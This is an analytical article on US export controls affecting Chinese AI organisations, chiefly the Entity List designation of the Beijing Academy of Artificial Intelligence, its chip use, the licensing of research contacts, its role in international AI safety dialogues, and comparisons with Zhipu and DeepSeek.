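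The first visible effect was a halt in deliveries. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had received instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to Financial Times reporting cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The halt may therefore be temporary, with shipments resuming as licenses arrive. Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centers in the region, and Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) forecasts a slowdown.

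The rule still allows some of the trade. The remote-access requirement applies worldwide, but only above the threshold and only if the shipper knows about the Chinese customers. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators in countries where the chips themselves don't need a license. That would be an awkward way to train a large model, which needs many chips working closely together, but it could be enough to run finished models for users.

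## The listing of BAAI and its effect on research

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trains AI models on servers other companies make and gives many of those models away. Its listing therefore raises two questions that Inspur's does not: whether an institute that publishes so much was also working for the military, and whether foreign researchers can still work with it.

In the March 2025 order, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring and trying to acquire US-origin items to support China's military modernization. BIS had made almost the same accusation against Inspur Group in 2023. It also wrote that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had developed "large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". This statement is more specific than anything BIS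 wrote about Inspur Group, but BIS did not identify a model, a chip, a military customer or an imported item.

BIS treated BAAI and the company as a pair without explaining how they are connected. Their unit numbers at 1 Zhongguancun East Road are B201D-1 and B201C-1, so their offices are probably next to each other. BIS called the six Inspur companies subsidiaries, but it did not describe this company as one or say who owns it. It also did not say what each of the two had developed, so the allegation about chips could be mainly about the company.

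License applications for exports to both face a presumption of denial, which is milder than the policy of denial for the other ten parties in the order, including Inspur's subsidiaries. BIS gave no reason for the difference, but it linked all ten of those parties to supercomputers.

### Comparing the charge with the public record

BAAI develops large AI models. By 2021 it had built Wudao, which the Beijing Municipal Government describes as China's first homegrown model on the scale of a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The dispute is over whether BAAI built any of its models for defense.

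BAAI rejected the charge within a day. It called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", said the decision had no factual basis and asked the US government to withdraw it, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that BAAI also argued that its research is publicly accessible.

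The word "private" is hard to reconcile with BAAI's founding. China's science ministry and the Beijing government established it in November 2018, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). The Beijing government's own account credits the city's science commission and Haidian District. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, lists BAAI among research institutions that the Chinese state funds mostly or entirely. But Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* translates BAAI's description of itself as "non-governmental". That may accurately describe its legal form, since an institute can be legally separate from the government and still depend on public money.

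BAAI had state funding, and its other backers included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Megvii. Megvii is on US restriction lists over its surveillance work, and in June 2026 the Defense Department added Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). Neither the state funding nor the other backers show that BAAI did defense work. The backers could have military or police customers without the institute working for those customers.

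The think tank's review contains some evidence in BAAI's favor. It describes close military links at Peng Cheng Lab, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen, including a formal collaboration with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology. It mentions no such links for BAAI, which it recommends as a partner for international cooperation on AI safety. However, the think tank was looking for safety partners rather than checking defense contracts, and its open sources would not have shown a secret project. BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, wrote a paper with Peng Cheng Lab's director, Gao Wen, in 2021, but it was about how humans might lose control of very capable AI.

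The claim about chips is more plausible than BAAI's reputation as a model developer might suggest, because BAAI has also shown an interest in computing hardware. "Intelligent system structures and chips" was one of its four original research areas, and the Beijing government credits it with the first accelerated training of a neural network based on PCM (apparently phase-change memory, which can do calculations as well as store data). Neither fact shows that BAAI designed an advanced chip or that the military wanted one.

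BAAI's open models don't show whether it did military work. The institute said it had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that the models had roughly 600 million downloads. Software often downloads the same model repeatedly, so the number of users is much smaller. An institute can publish most of its work and still do some in secret. The Chinese military can also download a public model, so its use of one wouldn't mean that BAAI had built it for defense.

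Neither BIS nor BAAI has provided the evidence that would help most in judging the dispute. BIS has not disclosed the purchases or projects behind its finding. In its statement, as the three news reports describe it, BAAI denies the factual basis in general terms but does not list its contracts or funders or specifically address the allegation about chips.

### Training on Nvidia and Moore Threads chips

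BAAI kept releasing models after the listing. *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presented a new version of BAAI's model for robots in July 2025, just over three months after the order, and was revised until September.

The next version, RoboBrain 2.5, is the best evidence of which chips BAAI was using. On January 9, 2026, BAAI released two variants, each with eight billion parameters. It trained one on a cluster of Nvidia chips and the other on a cluster from Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer. The two have the same architecture and training data and perform similarly, according to BAAI's release notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

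This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that BAAI can already do some of its training without Nvidia chips. The institute had to get its training software working on both makes of chip, which is often the hardest part of switching. But eight billion parameters is small next to Wudao's trillion, so similar results at this size don't show that BAAI could train a very large model on Chinese chips. The release notes also don't give the number of chips or the training time, so the Moore Threads version may have taken much longer or cost more.

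The Nvidia cluster isn't evidence that anyone broke the rules. The notes don't include the chip model or the date BAAI got access to the cluster. BAAI could have bought the chips before March 2025, and the listing did not require it to stop using hardware it already had. It could also have rented them, and a model of this size probably needs less computing power than the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

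It is less clear whether BAAI relies on Intel. BAAI mentions only the accelerators in its notes, so the central processors in its servers could come from Intel, AMD or a Chinese company. The listing could still affect BAAI's access to these processors, because the footnote 4 rule also applies to ordinary processors.

### Which research contacts need a license

The license requirement applies to goods, software and technology, so an American researcher can lecture or advise BAAI's staff without a license unless the lecture or advice passes on technology subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Chen's statement that American companies need Washington's approval to supply BAAI with US products or services is therefore too broad in including services.

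Two provisions of the EAR protect most ordinary academic contact. Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software, meaning material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. This includes journal articles, code on open websites and material distributed freely at conferences open to the interested public. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. It doesn't exclude the equipment they use or confidential technology that a company contributes to the project.

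| Contact with BAAI | License needed because of the listing? |
|---|---|
| A US company ships it a server, a robot part or a cooling fan | Yes |
| A US company sends it confidential source code or chip designs | Yes |
| A US university researcher writes a paper with its staff, sharing only results they intend to publish | Usually no |
| Its staff download a public American model or attend an open conference | No |
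| It posts its own models on an American website | No |

BAAI still publishes its work on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. It released RoboBrain 2.5 there and added a smaller version in March 2026. Its page on the site shows 169 models and 122 datasets. BAAI counted nearly 100 datasets at the time of the listing, so it has probably published more since then, although the two figures may cover different collections.

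The red flag on dealings with a listed party may deter people from contacts that are legal. A university that wants to work with BAAI has to check what each side will share, and its lawyers may find it simpler to refuse. Robotics projects are especially awkward because researchers often need to exchange hardware as well as papers.

### AI safety dialogues

BAAI has been one of the main Chinese hosts of discussions about extreme risks from AI. In 2019 it convened the group behind the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous research on the potential risks of superintelligence. Its 2023 and 2024 conferences included forums on AI safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the speakers.

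BAAI was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. People from BAAI signed the statements from all three meetings held before the listing, and the institute helped host the second, in Beijing in 2024. Participants at that meeting discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks" from misuse and loss of control.

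The think tank considered the institute's technical work on safety less important. BAAI runs FlagEval, a platform for testing AI models, which includes a category for safety and values. Some of its tests check whether a model would help with cyberattacks or other crimes, and others check whether it "maliciously slanders" the Chinese Communist Party. As of October 2024, FlagEval had no tests for whether a model could escape human control. Losing BAAI as a host would therefore probably hurt international safety work more than losing access to its tests.

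The Wire China reported that the listing was set to make it harder for countries to work together on the risks of AI. BAAI said the decision had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". The law doesn't restrict open meetings, so this harm would come mostly from caution among universities, companies and officials who don't want to be associated with a listed organization.

The listing most restricts technical cooperation on some of the safety work that researchers have good reasons not to publish. Safety researchers sometimes keep their tests for dangerous abilities private, because a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could itself be useful to an attacker. An American company would normally need a license to give BAAI such a test, and the reviewing departments would start from a presumption of denial. The company wouldn't need a license if it published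 the test, but publishing would make the test available to everyone.

The dialogues have continued since the listing, with meetings in Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. In London, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists signed a statement on AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The listing didn't end scientific contact between China and the West. But Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two of the dialogues' four founders, are at Tsinghua University, so the series could continue without BAAI.

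The security argument for the listing doesn't depend on BAAI having signed a military contract. Beijing has encouraged the Chinese military and state-owned defense conglomerates to work more closely with the civilian sector, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. If methods and trained people move easily from a state-funded laboratory to the military, American equipment at the laboratory can help the military too. This is a reasonable case for limiting what BAAI can buy, but it would apply to almost any good AI laboratory in China. It also doesn't establish what BIS alleged, that BAAI had already developed models and chips for defense.

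The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. The rules already allow the United States to deny BAAI advanced chips while encouraging BAAI's staff to attend safety meetings. BIS could make such contacts easier by stating publicly that they are welcome, or by reviewing applications for safety tests case by case, much as it promised to do for the three genetics companies in 2023.

### Zhipu and DeepSeek

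The Bureau of Industry and Security had already added another developer of large language models, the Beijing company Zhipu, and several of its affiliates to the Entity List in January 2025, about ten weeks before BAAI. BAAI and Zhipu are closely connected. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who led BAAI's center for open data research, is also Zhipu's chief scientist.

Zhipu's reply was similar to BAAI's, but more confident. It said that the decision lacked a factual basis and that the listing would not substantially affect its business because it already had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). Less than a year later, on January 8, 2026, it went public in Hong Kong. The flotation shows that Zhipu could still raise money, but it doesn't show whether the company could get all the chips it wanted. BAAI relies on public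 funding, so it is even less exposed to investors' concerns.

The US government has treated DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind some of China's best-known models, differently from BAAI. In June 2026 it held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to a trade blacklist, according to OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks* (2026). It did so despite concerns that the firms were supporting China's military and intelligence services and trying to get American AI technology illicitly. Those concerns sound at least as serious as the published case against BAAI. BIS had also suspended the Affiliates Rule by then, so the government may have been reluctant to add restrictions on Chinese companies in general.

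The three cases also show that state ownership is a poor predictor of which organizations get listed. Government bodies hold 4.9 percent of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University holds another 3.5 percent. The state holds 0.28 percent of DeepSeek's Chinese operating company, and the founder holds 81.6 percent. Zhipu is much closer to DeepSeek than to BAAI on this measure, yet BIS listed Zhipu first.

The delay gave DeepSeek a practical advantage over Inspur and BAAI, because as an unlisted company it kept its access to ordinary American server parts and its chance of getting Nvidia's H200.
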